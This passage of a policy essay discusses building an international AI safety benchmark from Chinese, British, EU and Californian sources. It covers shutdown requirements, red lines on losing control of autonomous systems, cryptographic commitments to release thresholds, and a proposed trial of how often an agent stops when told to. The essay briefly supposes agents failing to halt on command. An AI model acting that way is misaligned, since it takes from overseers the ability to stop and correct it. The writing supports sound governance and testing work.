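International standards are the easiest way to bring Chinese sources into a shared benchmark. If an ISO or ITU standard adopted TC260's shutdown requirement, a Californian developer could cite the international text without anyone having to decide whether a Chinese text qualifies.

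A company that wrote "we follow the TC260 instructions on emergency shutdown" into its framework would probably be making a promise enforceable in California, even though the guidance is voluntary in China. Citing a clause from the shared benchmark would have the same effect, which is a good reason to word each clause so that a court could tell whether the company had complied.

An American company has little to gain politically from citing TC260. A Chinese developer that came under the Californian law would have much more reason to, since it could use one set of procedures to satisfy both governments. British-style regulators could also consider Chinese sources, because ONR's list of sources includes national and international standards bodies without saying that they must be British. In each case, the regulator would still have to decide whether the practice was good enough.

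### A common floor or the weakest text?

One argument for a common minimum standard is that companies can move between jurisdictions. Yao and colleagues warn that a developer could train its models where rules are loose and process its data where privacy protection is weak, which may push governments to compete by lowering their standards. A minimum that applied everywhere would reduce that temptation.

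Cost is a second reason. Yao and colleagues cite a forecast by the research firm IDC that by 2028 differences between national laws will force about 70% of multinational companies to run separate AI systems in different regions. A short safety benchmark would do little to change that, because many of the differences concern issues like data and privacy, but it could save a developer from writing three versions of the same shutdown test.

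Zeng and colleagues argue more broadly for a common framework centred on the UN, because models and data cross borders and no country can control the risks alone or escape them. This argument is persuasive for published weights and cyberattacks, but it does not show that the framework has to be universal from the start. Waiting for every country would delay rules that the few countries with frontier developers could agree on sooner.

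The main objection is that a shared benchmark would be diluted. Half the practices in the table qualify only in a weaker form, and a developer could truthfully say that it met the international benchmark without testing whether its model could help with biological weapons. That would be worse than no benchmark if customers and regulators took the claim as proof of safety.

To reduce the danger, the benchmark could pair each agreed clause with the strongest version found in any source, so readers see what the compromise left out. It could also state that stricter local rules still apply, so nobody treats the shared list as a ceiling.

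Yao and colleagues seem to accept a low minimum standard. They think a single high global standard is unlikely soon and recommend starting with narrower cross-border problems, including cyberattacks and model misuse. They also want firm red lines for intolerable risks, such as losing control of highly autonomous systems. This combination suits a benchmark better than one general level of strictness, but governments will find the red lines hardest to agree on.

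### Sharing tests without sharing secrets

Some safety information is dangerous to exchange. A detailed biology test can show an attacker which steps matter, and a good hacking test may contain working attacks. Governments also worry about revealing their companies' abilities to a rival. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, likens their competition to the one between the United States and the Soviet Union.

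These worries came up in December 2025, when 76 experts from 16 countries met in London to discuss red lines for AI. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* reports that participants considered coordination between the United States and China a precondition for any universal red line on loss of control. They also expected governments and companies to cite national security to justify exemptions.

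Most of the draft benchmark needs no sensitive information. Two countries can agree on what an agent's log should contain without showing each other any logs. Evaluation software is already used across borders, too. Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, uses Britain's Inspect tool.

Thresholds are harder, because a developer may not want to publish the exact result that would stop a release. A cryptographic commitment, an idea from the London meeting, could help. Before testing begins, the developer would publish a short code computed from its threshold document. The code does not reveal the document, but if the developer later shows the document to an inspector, the inspector can recompute the code and confirm that the text has not changed. This would catch a developer that moved its threshold after seeing the results, though it would not show that the threshold was sensible or that the developer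 ran the test honestly.

### Recognising rules without inspecting companies

Mutual recognition can mean that a country accepts that another country's requirement is as good as its own, or that it accepts the other country's finding that a particular company has met that requirement. The second needs far more trust because regulators can't easily inspect companies abroad. CAC has no inspectors in San Francisco, and the EU's AI Office has none in Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based.

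The benchmark should therefore recognise equivalent requirements and leave each regulator to judge the evidence of compliance. A European regulator could agree that TC260's shutdown instruction is equivalent to the EU's stop button requirement, then ask a Chinese developer for the test record. The developer would not have to build two controls, and no regulator would have to accept a certificate from an inspector it has no reason to trust.

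Outsiders can test a model without inspecting its developer, as with Kimi K3. But they cannot see whether a company wrote its threshold before the test, whether a committee delayed a launch, or how the company protects unreleased weights. Recognizing those practices without an inspection would mean relying on the company's own account.

CAICT and Britain's institute could run a small trial of the halting clause to see how far shared testing can go. Each would test the same open-weight agent on its own computers and publish how often the agent stopped when told to. The Singapore report describes a similar use of Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests how models behave as agents. Anthropic and OpenAI used it in a joint exercise, and Britain's institute used it in its own testing. Neither institute in the trial would need access to the other's secrets or to any company's offices. If one reported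 that the agent always stopped and the other that it failed to stop a third of the time, the drafters would know that the clause was too vague before any regulator relied on it.
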